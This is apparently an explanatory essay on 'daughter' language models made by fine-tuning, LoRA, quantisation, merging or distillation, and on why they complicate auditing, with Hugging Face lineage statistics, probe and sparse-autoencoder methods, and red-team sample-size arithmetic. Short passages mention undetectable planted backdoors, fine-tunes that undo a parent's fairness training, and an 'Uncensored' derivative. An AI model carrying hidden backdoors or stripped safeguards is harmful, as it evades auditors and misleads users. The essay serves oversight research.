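# Daughter models and the opacity of deployed language models

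## Daughter models and the senses in which a language model is opaque

A daughter model is a language model made by altering the weights of an existing one, whether by training it further, compressing it, or blending it with another. Other terms in the literature are child, derivative and fine-tune. Few organisations can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so developers usually adapt one that a company such as Meta or Alibaba has released. Many of these adapted models end up on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there.

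This matters to anyone who wants to explain or audit a language model, because researchers have time to study only a few models closely. A chatbot user may be using a grandchild of one of those few, made when one company retrained the model for customer service and another compressed the result to save money. How far the earlier findings hold for that grandchild is largely a question for experiment, but even asking it requires some vocabulary.

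### Weights, pretraining and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The computation consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the fixed numbers it multiplies by. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024, has about eight billion weights. They are arranged in large tables, called matrices, in 32 layers that process the text one after another. Anyone who has the file of weights can run, copy and change the model.

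Pretraining is the long first round of training, which starts from random weights. The developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little after every batch so that the correct tokens become more probable. Meta did this with about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A model fresh from pretraining continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant, so Meta also released an "Instruct" version, trained further on sample instructions and on human preferences between answers.

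Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed, they change with every word. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer passes on a list of 4,096 numbers for each token (*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, 2025). Much of the research on the inner workings of language models involves trying to interpret those lists.

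### How developers make a daughter

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. If Φ₀ is the parent's weights, the daughter's weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. An eight-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up about 16 gigabytes, and so does every full fine-tune of it.

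Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves the parent's weight matrices fixed and learns a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the parent's matrices, and B and A are two thin matrices whose entries are set by training. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training sets 131,072 numbers, which is 1/128 of the number in W, or about 0.78%. The product BA is also 4,096 by 4,096 and can change every entry of W, but only in a restricted way, because each row of BA is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count for one matrix as the rank times the total number of inputs and outputs.

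The saving is larger for a whole model, since developers often adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two in each layer, the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the value matrix is 4,096 by 1,024. A rank-16 update to both has 212,992 numbers per layer, or about 6.8 million over 32 layers. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the model's size, and the file takes up about 14 megabytes. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and shrank the file for each adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred adapted models would need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full fine-tunes.

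Daughters multiply in large part because updates can take little storage and computing. A 14-megabyte file may change a model's behaviour a little or a great deal, and we can't tell which from its size.

The developer can publish B and A as an adapter that works only with the parent, or compute the sum W + BA and publish that. The sum has the same form as any other complete set of weights. Only someone who knows the parent and has its weights can subtract them from the sum to recover the update, which is exact apart from rounding.

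Quantisation needs no new training data. It stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model runs on cheaper hardware. At four bits, each stored weight can take only 16 values, and the 16-gigabyte file shrinks to roughly four gigabytes. Hugging Face advises developers to consider putting quantised versions in a separate repository, so one fine-tune can easily become several public models.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model, in the simplest case by averaging them entry by entry. It can be done without training, so an amateur with a laptop can merge two role-play models that other amateurs have fine-tuned and upload the result the same evening.

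Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. The stronger model, the teacher, answers a large number of questions, and the developer trains the other, the student, to produce similar answers. A student that starts from random weights has no parent. Developers usually save resources by starting from an existing model, and the student is then that model's daughter. Writing instructions into the prompt doesn't make a daughter, because prompting instructs a model "without changing its parameters", as Google's short online course *LLMs* puts it. Two chatbots with different names and manners can therefore run on identical weights.

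### A small family tree

Four real models are enough to show the terms of kinship.

| Model | Maker | Parent | How the maker produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | none | pretraining |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | Llama-3.1-8B | training on instructions and preferences |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek | Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-FP8-Dynamic | Jam and Tea Studios | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | quantisation to 8 bits |

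A parent is the model whose weights were the starting point for another. Llama-3.1-8B is the root model, the pretrained model from which the whole family descends. The Instruct version and DeepSeek's model are siblings because they share a parent. A model's lineage is the chain of parents leading back to the root. The 8-bit version's lineage runs through DeepSeek's model to Llama-3.1-8B. Real families have more branches than this example. Laufer and colleagues drew the tree of Granite 3.1, an IBM model with 146 recorded descendants over five generations. It had eighteen daughters, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies, and only two had daughters of their own. A merged model has two or more parents, so its lineage forks and its family is not strictly a tree.

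DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a harder case than the table suggests. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights that works through a problem at length before answering. To offer smaller models, the company fine-tuned existing ones from the Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it made this one by starting from Llama-3.1-8B and making two to three passes over about 800,000 training samples. The daughter's weights therefore descend from Llama, and its habit of long reasoning comes from R1, though it contains none of R1's weights. The habit carried over fairly well. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the small model solved 50.4% of problems and R1 solved 79.8%, according to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B*.

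If descent means descent of weights, the parent is Llama-3.1-8B and R1 is only a teacher. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, use a broader definition. They count as a direct dependency anything that affects a model's training or weights, including the models that generated or filtered its data, so R1 belongs in the ancestry as much as Llama does. They traced the public documents of four releases using this definition and found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. Defining descent by weights suits questions about a model's internals, because the daughter starts with its parent's weights and none of its teacher's. It suits questions about behaviour less well, because an auditor who looked only at Llama-3.1-8B would have little idea what to expect from the distilled model on a mathematics problem.

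### Three causes of opacity

Opacity is the lack of knowledge of how a model turns an input into an output, whatever the cause. Philosophers have divided it in several ways, and the best-known division is Jenna Burrell's (2016), which *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises. A system can be opaque because its developers conceal it, because its users lack the training to understand it, or because its workings do not fit the terms in which humans reason. A slightly different division is more useful for daughter models, because users' lack of training has little to do with a model's ancestry and Burrell's list has no separate category for not knowing which model one is dealing with.

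Sometimes a model's weights are available but nobody understands them. Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B and inspect all eight billion numbers, but no one can tell from them why it answered a given question as it did. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many parts for a person to check, from systems that are opaque in principle, which neither user nor developer may be able to understand. Training is also hard to understand, and every fine-tuned daughter has been through at least two training processes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the question of how a finished network reaches its predictions from the question of how training produced that network, and argues that progress on the second would probably help with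 the first.

In other cases the developer withholds the weights or the training data. Adhikesaven and colleagues sort developers into three groups: fully closed (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini), partially open, with technical reports but limited transparency (Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen), and fully open (Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and a few others). The developer chooses this kind of opacity and could end it by publishing. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls opacity that comes from power structures "shallow" for a similar reason, although it can be the hardest obstacle for an outside auditor to overcome.

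Finally, the user may not know which model is answering, or what it descends from. A company that offers a chatbot need not tell its customers whose weights it runs. The problem can also arise when the weights are published. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 comparison of language models, tested distilled models of four sizes using Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. It used Ollama's names for them, from "deepseek-r1:8b" up to "deepseek-r1:70b". According to DeepSeek's table, the smallest and largest descend from Llama and the two in the middle from Qwen. A reader could therefore mistake a comparison of two families for a comparison of one model in four sizes. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) describes an 8-billion-weight distilled model with 36 layers and a Qwen2.5 parent, which matches no model in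 DeepSeek's table. The only model of that size in the table has 32 layers and descends from Llama.

### Tools for reading activations

Researchers have built tools to reduce opacity when a model's weights are available but not understood. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from the model's activations. To detect dangerous requests, for example, a researcher could run 500 dangerous and 500 harmless requests through Llama-3.1-8B and record the 4,096 activations at a middle layer at the end of each request. She would then fit a weighted sum of those activations that is high for dangerous requests and low for harmless ones. This weighted sum is the probe, and it can score a new request before the model starts writing its response.

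AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well such scores separate two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. If two dangerous requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a dangerous request with a harmless one. The dangerous request scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 0.75.

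The AUC doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount, and this limitation matters for daughters. If fine-tuning raised all four scores by 0.5, the AUC would still be 0.75, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.65 would go from flagging two of the requests to flagging all four.

A probe finds only the property its maker was looking for. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once, which people can try to interpret. Its encoder turns the list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, with every negative value set to zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for using many features at a time. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the formulas. The feature list has to be longer because networks often represent more features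 than they have dimensions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so a single activation takes part in several features.

Suppose a feature is active on "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Toulouse" and on almost nothing else. A researcher would infer the label "French cities" from these examples. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse autoencoders on the layers and sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each, and published them so that others would not have to repeat the work.

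Other researchers use model diffing, the study of differences between two models, usually a parent and its daughter. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that works on both models together.

### What a new daughter changes

A new daughter model adds another set of weights to understand, and explanations of the parent may not apply to it. The parent itself becomes no harder to understand. Running the parent's interpretability tools on the daughter does not show whether the explanations still apply. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has layers of the same width as Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe or sparse autoencoder built for the parent will run on the daughter's activations and return numbers whether or not the old labels still fit. If they do fit, the daughter adds little work for an auditor. A parent and daughter that differ by one known round of training also make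 a useful natural experiment.

Information withheld about a parent model is also missing for its daughter models, and the maker of each daughter can withhold more. A participant in the forum discussion *Can a derivative of non-open-source AI be considered Open Source AI?* gives the example of Tulu 70B, for which the Allen Institute for AI carefully documented its fine-tuning data and code. However, the institute started from Llama 2 70B, whose pretraining data Meta keeps closed, and documenting the fine-tuning cannot disclose that data. A company can also fine-tune a fully open parent on private data and offer the result only through a website.

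A new daughter model most directly worsens ignorance of the model's identity, because it adds another model that might be answering and another link between parent and daughter to record. On Hugging Face, recording that link falls to the uploader, who can name the parent in the model card, the document published with a model to describe its origin, use and limits. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* provides a "base_model" field for this purpose, but the company tells developers in its own course that cards ["are not a requirement when publishing models"]. For example, the user wsdsb111 published *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-GGUF*, a version of DeepSeek's model, with a 24-byte card that gives only the licence.

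Even with a fuller card, a model's family tree can be missing an ancestor. Unsloth published a copy of the same model with card text taken from DeepSeek, which traces the weights to Llama. But the family tree on the page, which Hugging Face draws from the declared parents, ends at DeepSeek.

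## The argument that daughter models compound opacity

Complete records would tell a user which model is answering and what it descends from, but not whether researchers' findings about the root model are true of the one she is using. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) described this difficulty in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, when there were far fewer daughter models. They asked whether a foundation model, their term for a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks, is better understood as one model or as many.

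### One model or many

On the one-model view, a foundation model uses a limited set of mechanisms for everything it does. A mechanism is a piece of internal computation with an identifiable job, such as adding two numbers. If GPT-3 adds the same way in a bare sum and in a word problem about apples, a researcher who works out that mechanism has explained part of how it solves both. On the many-models view, the network is closer to a collection of separate expert models stored in one file. Bommasani and colleagues thought it unlikely, for example, that the weights GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French.

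They treated the two views as ends of a spectrum and left open where real models fall. If adaptations of a model share its mechanisms, understanding them all may be tractable. If the mechanisms are independent, researchers must analyse each adaptation separately, and every new one brings "profound uncertainty".

Fine-tuning a parent to make a daughter can alter the parent's mechanisms as well as reuse them. A parent with a few shared mechanisms is easier to explain, but altering one could affect every behaviour that depends on it. In a parent made of separate experts, by contrast, training for customer service might not affect French translation. Shared mechanisms therefore help someone auditing the daughter only if fine-tuning leaves them intact.

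### The premises

The pessimistic case runs as follows:

1. Auditors and researchers establish their findings for particular weights.
2. A daughter has different weights.
3. No general guarantee limits how far behaviour moves when the weights move a little.
4. Checking costs effort for each model.

The conclusion is that the amount of unexamined behaviour grows with the number of daughters. This follows only if auditing effort grows more slowly than the number of models. Even if the total grows, a particular daughter may be no harder to understand than its parent.

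### Findings belong to a version

Reliability engineers have long tied their claims to a fixed version of a system and fixed conditions of use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the same rule to chatbots. In one hypothetical example from the paper, a customer-support service passes if auditors are 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure. This reliability claim covers one version of the service, including the model's weights. Fine-tuning the model produces a new version, for which the claim may still be true but nobody has yet established it.

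Zhao counts the weights as only part of the version, along with the company's standing instructions to the model, the documents it can look up and the filters on its answers. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines, a separate classifier labels the situation a mental health crisis, and the company gets a formal report on her. An audit of the language model alone could miss the problem, whether the model was a parent or a daughter. Some of the opacity of deployed systems would therefore remain even if nobody fine-tuned models.

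### How a small change can flip a decision

Imagine a classifier with two weights that decides on loans. It computes

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt

with income and debt both on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves the loan if the score is above zero. The parent's weights are 1.00 and −1.00. An applicant with income 0.50 and debt 0.49 scores 0.01, so the parent approves the loan. Now suppose fine-tuning lowers the first weight to 0.97. The same applicant scores 0.485 − 0.49 = −0.005, and the daughter refuses. An applicant with income 0.90 and debt 0.20 goes from 0.70 to 0.673 and gets the loan from both. An auditor who tried only applicants of the second kind would conclude that nothing had changed.

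For this classifier, no score moves by more than 0.03, so everyone the parent scored above 0.03 or below −0.03 is guaranteed to keep the same decision. A similar calculation for a language model is much less useful, because a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one. If each layer could at most double a difference, one that arose in the first of 32 layers could grow by a factor of 2³¹, or about two billion. Real differences presumably grow far less, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and one this loose rules out almost nothing. Language models also write one token at a time, so when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can switch which one the model writes, and that token then affects the rest of the answer.

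Formal verification offers better guarantees for small networks. It proves that a property holds for every input in a range, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample. According to Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, existing verifiers had to start from scratch after even a slight change to the weights. The verifiers they studied split a problem into pieces until each one can be settled. Their tool, IVAN, records the splits that worked for the original network and reuses them on the updated one. In their worked example, this cuts the number of pieces to analyse from nine to three. They also proved that the record stays the same if the weights move less than a certain amount. IVAN made verification 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

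The premise is therefore too strong if it means that no guarantee is possible. But nobody has a useful guarantee for models with billions of weights, and it is hard even to state "gives no dangerous medical advice" as a property that a verifier could check.

A daughter model also does not automatically inherit its parent's properties. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned from a parent whose developer had trained it to satisfy a fairness criterion. They found that the daughter's developer could undo the parent's fairness, though with worse results on other goals.

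Another of their results probably doesn't apply to daughters, though it looks even worse for them. It is about a hiring tool built from several companies' models, where one model extracts the text of an application, another rates the candidate and a third recommends whom to hire. Each company explains only its own model, by approximating how small changes in the input change the output, and the last company combines the explanations. Hopkins and colleagues proved that the error of the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. But the models in this chain pass outputs to one another, whereas a great-granddaughter of Llama is a single network. Anyone who can run it can approximate its behaviour directly, without explanations from the makers of its ancestors, so the theorem gives no reason to expect exponentially worse explanations with each generation of fine-tuning.

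### The cost of checking every descendant

If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is 0.999ⁿ. Kaur (2026) calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 prompts. The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n when n trials produce no failure. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

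If a model answers about 3,000 prompts without a failure, an auditor can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Testing all 146 recorded descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 this way would take about 438,000 prompts. Even then, if every descendant failed at exactly that rate, about seven would pass by chance. To be 95% confident in all 146 results at once, the auditor would need about 8,000 prompts for each model, or almost 1.2 million in total. Ruling out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 would take ten times as many.

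These figures depend on the test prompts resembling real use, which is doubtful. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but there was no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. The problem is worse for daughters because their uses differ. Prompts that represent the work of a customer-service model are a poor test of a role-play model with the same parent.

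The rule also requires independent prompts, but test sets often contain many variants of the same request. If each request has 25 variants, and the results for those variants have a modest correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 880 independent ones.

A computer can easily send 438,000 prompts, but deciding what counts as a failure for each daughter and checking that the scores are right are harder. Some of this work carries over. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors can reuse a test that looks only at outputs even when the developer changes the model's architecture. AI may also take over more of the labour. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical models by querying them through a calculator.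 If such auditors prove reliable, auditing each daughter could take much less work, though each would still need its own run.

### What outputs alone can't show

More prompts of the same kind may not help if the failures occur under conditions that the test rarely includes. Suppose a model behaves badly with users who write abusively, and the auditor's prompts are nearly all polite. Let ε be the share of abusive prompts in the test, δ their share in real use, and L the extra harm they cause on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved that in the worst case any estimate of real-world risk from m test prompts has an expected error of at least

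(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If one test prompt in 10,000 is abusive, half of real prompts are, and L is 1, then testing with 3,000 prompts leaves an expected error of at least nine percentage points. If none of those prompts produced a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. If auditors choose each prompt based on earlier answers, the minimum expected error is much lower but still above zero.

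An auditor with access to activations can overcome these limits. With samples from real use and a probe that recognises the dangerous condition, she can estimate the risk as precisely as she likes. The number of samples she needs grows as 1/γ², where γ is the probe's quality, close to 0 if it is guessing and 1 if it is perfect. If fine-tuning halved the quality of a probe built for the parent, she would need four times as many samples.

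Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such behaviour can be impossible to detect in a classifier. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors who see only a system's outputs can't study its components separately and often get unreliable explanations.

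All these limits apply to root models too, but daughter models add more makers that users have to trust and more differences between test conditions and real use.

### Do daughters keep their parent's machinery?

Optimists will reply that the argument treats every daughter model as if it were unrelated to its parent. A LoRA update can be tiny compared with the model, and most of the parent's internal mechanisms may remain intact. Even inherited flaws, which Bommasani and colleagues regard as a danger, help auditors. Once they find a flaw in Llama, they know what to look for in thousands of other models.

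In the loan example, however, one of the two weights stayed the same and the decision still flipped. Whether an explanation still holds depends on whether the part it relies on has changed. Researchers could test this by using their explanation of a mechanism in a parent, such as the one that makes it refuse dangerous requests, to predict what each of fifty daughters will refuse. If nearly all the predictions were correct, and some measurement of the weights or activations identified the exceptions in advance, auditors could concentrate on those. If predictions failed without warning, every daughter would need its own examination.

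### The parent as a reference point

A daughter may also be easier to understand than a model built from scratch, because an auditor who has its parent at least knows where its training started. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that small networks trained separately on the same kind of task can solve it by different mechanisms, so reverse engineering one was not enough to understand the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still describes it as an open question whether conclusions carry over between families of large models.

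*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalizes this kind of advantage as the auditor's prior, which is the set of models she can reasonably expect to find. Knowing the parent makes that set smaller. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor receives the parent, the daughter and the training data, and rates the daughter's risk from 0 to 10.

The parent's record can count as evidence too. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed a cautious statistical method for using an old system's failure history to assess its replacement. A simple version of this reasoning works for daughters. If an auditor is 95% sure that the parent fails less than once in 1,000 prompts, and 90% sure that the daughter fails no more often than the parent, she can be at least 85% sure that the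 daughter meets the same standard. The 90% is hard to justify. By Kaur's calculation, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts per model, while showing that a single model fails on less than 1% of prompts takes only 299.

Knowing a model's parent therefore reduces the work of checking it but doesn't eliminate it. If the 2.4-fold speedup that Ugare and colleagues measured on small image classifiers held for Granite's family, verifying 146 descendants would still take as long as verifying about 61 models from scratch. The advantage also shrinks when intermediate models are missing. Subtracting a root's weights from a grandchild's gives the sum of two rounds of changes, and the auditor can't tell from the sum which maker made which changes.

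Whether daughter models make auditing harder depends largely on what developers would have done without them. Daughters are easier to audit than new models each trained from scratch, but harder to audit than the unchanged parent with instructions written into the prompt. The second alternative seems more realistic, given the cost of pretraining. To test directly how much access to the parent helps auditors, researchers could give two groups the same daughters with planted flaws, show the parents to only one group, and compare how many flaws each group found and how long it took.

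### Daughters that hardly anyone uses

Counting models may exaggerate the problem, because downloads on Hugging Face are heavily concentrated on a few of them. Software engineers faced a similar question about counting bugs. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, if three of Granite's 146 descendants handled 95% of the family's conversations, 9,000 prompts would cover nearly all of its use.

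This is a good reason to audit popular daughters first. But download counts aren't enough to determine whether it also refutes the argument, because they don't measure how models are used. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while automated software may download another thousands of times for tests. Hosting companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of conversations each model handles and the kind of work it does. The kind of work matters because a daughter with only 200 users may be giving them medical advice.

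## What public records show about the number, ancestry and documentation of daughter models

An auditor who wants to start with the daughters people use must first find them and learn what they descend from. For open models, the main public record is Hugging Face, where uploaders can declare a model's parent. Laufer and colleagues collected these declarations for all 1.86 million models on the site in July 2025 and used them to build family trees.

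### From tags to family trees

Each model on Hugging Face has metadata, a short machine-readable record that can include its licence, task and supported languages. If the uploader of a fine-tune has declared its parent, the metadata also contains the tag "base_model:finetune:" followed by the parent's name. Laufer and colleagues drew an arrow from parent to daughter for every such tag, and did the same for declared adapters, merges and quantised copies. A program can find the 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, by looking up every model whose metadata lists Granite as the parent, then every model whose metadata lists one of those, and so on until it finds no more. Some lineages in the data are nearly 40 generations long, although many families consist mostly of a popular parent and its direct daughters.

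The number of daughter models is hard to determine. Laufer and colleagues compared relatives using about 191,000 fine-tuning links, but could trace fine-tuning back to a grandparent in only about 41,000 cases. Their licence comparison covers 320,065 pairs of parent and daughter. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports 3.02 million recorded relations for the same snapshot, which is more than the number of models. None of these figures counts the daughters, because a merged model has several parents and many uploaders don't declare any parent.

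The totals also include much more than language models. The model with the most recorded daughters was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, and the most downloaded was a classifier that detects explicit pictures.

### Siblings with similar labels

Laufer and colleagues also measured how much models resemble their relatives. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each common term, and compared two lists v and w by the cosine of the angle between them:

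similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom corrects for the lengths of the lists. Scores range from 0, for two models with no terms in common, to 1, for two with identical terms. The main version of the measure gives rare terms more weight, so a term that appears on 1% of models counts fifty times as much as one that appears on half of them.

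As a small example that ignores rarity, suppose a parent has the terms "llama3.1", "en", "de" and "fr". One daughter has "apache-2.0", "en", "trl" and "medical", and another has "apache-2.0", "en", "trl" and "roleplay". ("Trl" is a popular software library for fine-tuning.) The daughters share three of their four terms, so their similarity is 0.75. Each shares only "en" with the parent, for a similarity of 0.25.

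Models from the same family had much more similar metadata than random pairs. Two fine-tunes of one parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent, which is the opposite of what random changes would produce. If each daughter kept 85% of its parent's traits and changed the rest at random, two siblings would agree on only about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). Siblings must therefore tend to change in the same ways, for example because their makers use the same software and choose the same licence.

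Laufer and colleagues compared the models' labels, not their weights or answers. In the example, a medical adviser and a role-play partner score 0.75, although an auditor would want to test them for quite different failures. The finding therefore gives no reason to think that an auditor would learn more about a model by auditing its sibling than by auditing their parent.

Language labels illustrate the gap. Parents with large families tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, usually including English. A developer who fine-tunes a Qwen model on English contracts may well tag the result as English only, but the daughter can presumably still answer questions in Chinese. An auditor who relied on the tag would not test whether those answers are safe.

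### Shorter cards and looser licences

In the census, 67% of models had a model card. The share was higher among known daughters, because models in family trees almost always had one. Most models without a card had no recorded relatives. But having a card did not guarantee that a model was well documented. Half of all cards had 238 words or fewer, and the shortest had 11 characters.

Laufer and colleagues found that a daughter's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, a drop of some 5,000 characters. This average counts a parent's card once for every daughter, so the long cards of a few popular models affect it heavily. Cards did keep getting shorter in later generations, but they did not necessarily halve in length each time.

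The length of a model card is a crude measure of how well it documents a model. A one-sentence card that names the parent model and links to the fine-tuning data, such as 20,000 customer-service chats, would help an auditor more than several pages copied from Meta's documentation. Readers of the census can't distinguish a short card like this from one that leaves out everything important.

About 30% of derivatives have a card with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantised copies, which suggests that fine-tuning software writes them. Software may record the parent and the training settings more reliably than a hurried uploader would, but it can't determine what the developer wants the model to do, or whether anyone has checked that the model does it.

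The daughter's licence also differed from its parent's in about 48,000 pairs, or 15% of those that Laufer and colleagues compared. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. When Gemma's daughters change licence, they most often switch to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which contain no such provisions. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms. In addition, a company that reads only a daughter's MIT licence has no reason to suspect that Google prohibited certain uses of the parent.

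These figures cover only models whose uploaders declared a parent. Those uploaders probably document their models better in other ways too, so daughters outside the trees may have even less documentation.

### Three million models, most of them hardly downloaded

By late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models, 72% more than the census had found fifteen months earlier. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, the number grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August, roughly 2,500 a day.

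Many daughter models descend from a few developers' models. According to Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506. The Qwen family was growing by 180 to 210 repositories a day. By the end of November it had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about Hugging Face's autumn report. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, which publishes quantised versions of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's.

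Large companies make daughters too. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the summer report, says most of the open models with over 100 billion weights released in the United States from January to July 2026 were altered versions of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tunes, and others were quantised copies or adaptations to particular hardware. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models in this period, more than any other company. Many were versions optimised for their own chips.

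A small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which used data up to August 2025, attributes 49.6% of downloads to 2,875 models. Researchers who study adoption therefore focus on fewer models. Lambert and Brand (2026), for example, follow about 1,500 mainline open models.

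This reduces the auditor's task, but it remains large. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts per model, so testing those 2,875 models would take about 8.6 million prompts. Testing the 1.5% of repositories that account for nearly all downloads, about 44,000 models, would take about 133 million. Many of these would need a different kind of test, because the most downloaded models are often not chatbots. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

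Nor does concentration mean that auditors can stick to root models, because some of the most popular models are themselves daughters. Of the 30 models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list in late October, at least eight had names that identified them as altered versions of another model. Several had far more downloads than their parents:

| Parent | Downloads of the parent | Downloads of a converted version |
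|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 117,000 | 1,380,000 |
| flint | 14,000 | 178,000 |
| Spark-X2.6-4B | 8,220 | 147,000 |

The converted versions in the table use GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own hardware, usually with fewer bits per weight. The counts may not be strictly comparable, because a user can download several files from the same repository. Even so, the twelvefold difference suggests that many people who say they use DeepSeek's model run a copy that someone else has compressed. Other models on the list are advertised as behaving differently from the original. One fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B with "Uncensored" in its name had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Qwen's original.

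### Ancestors that supplied data

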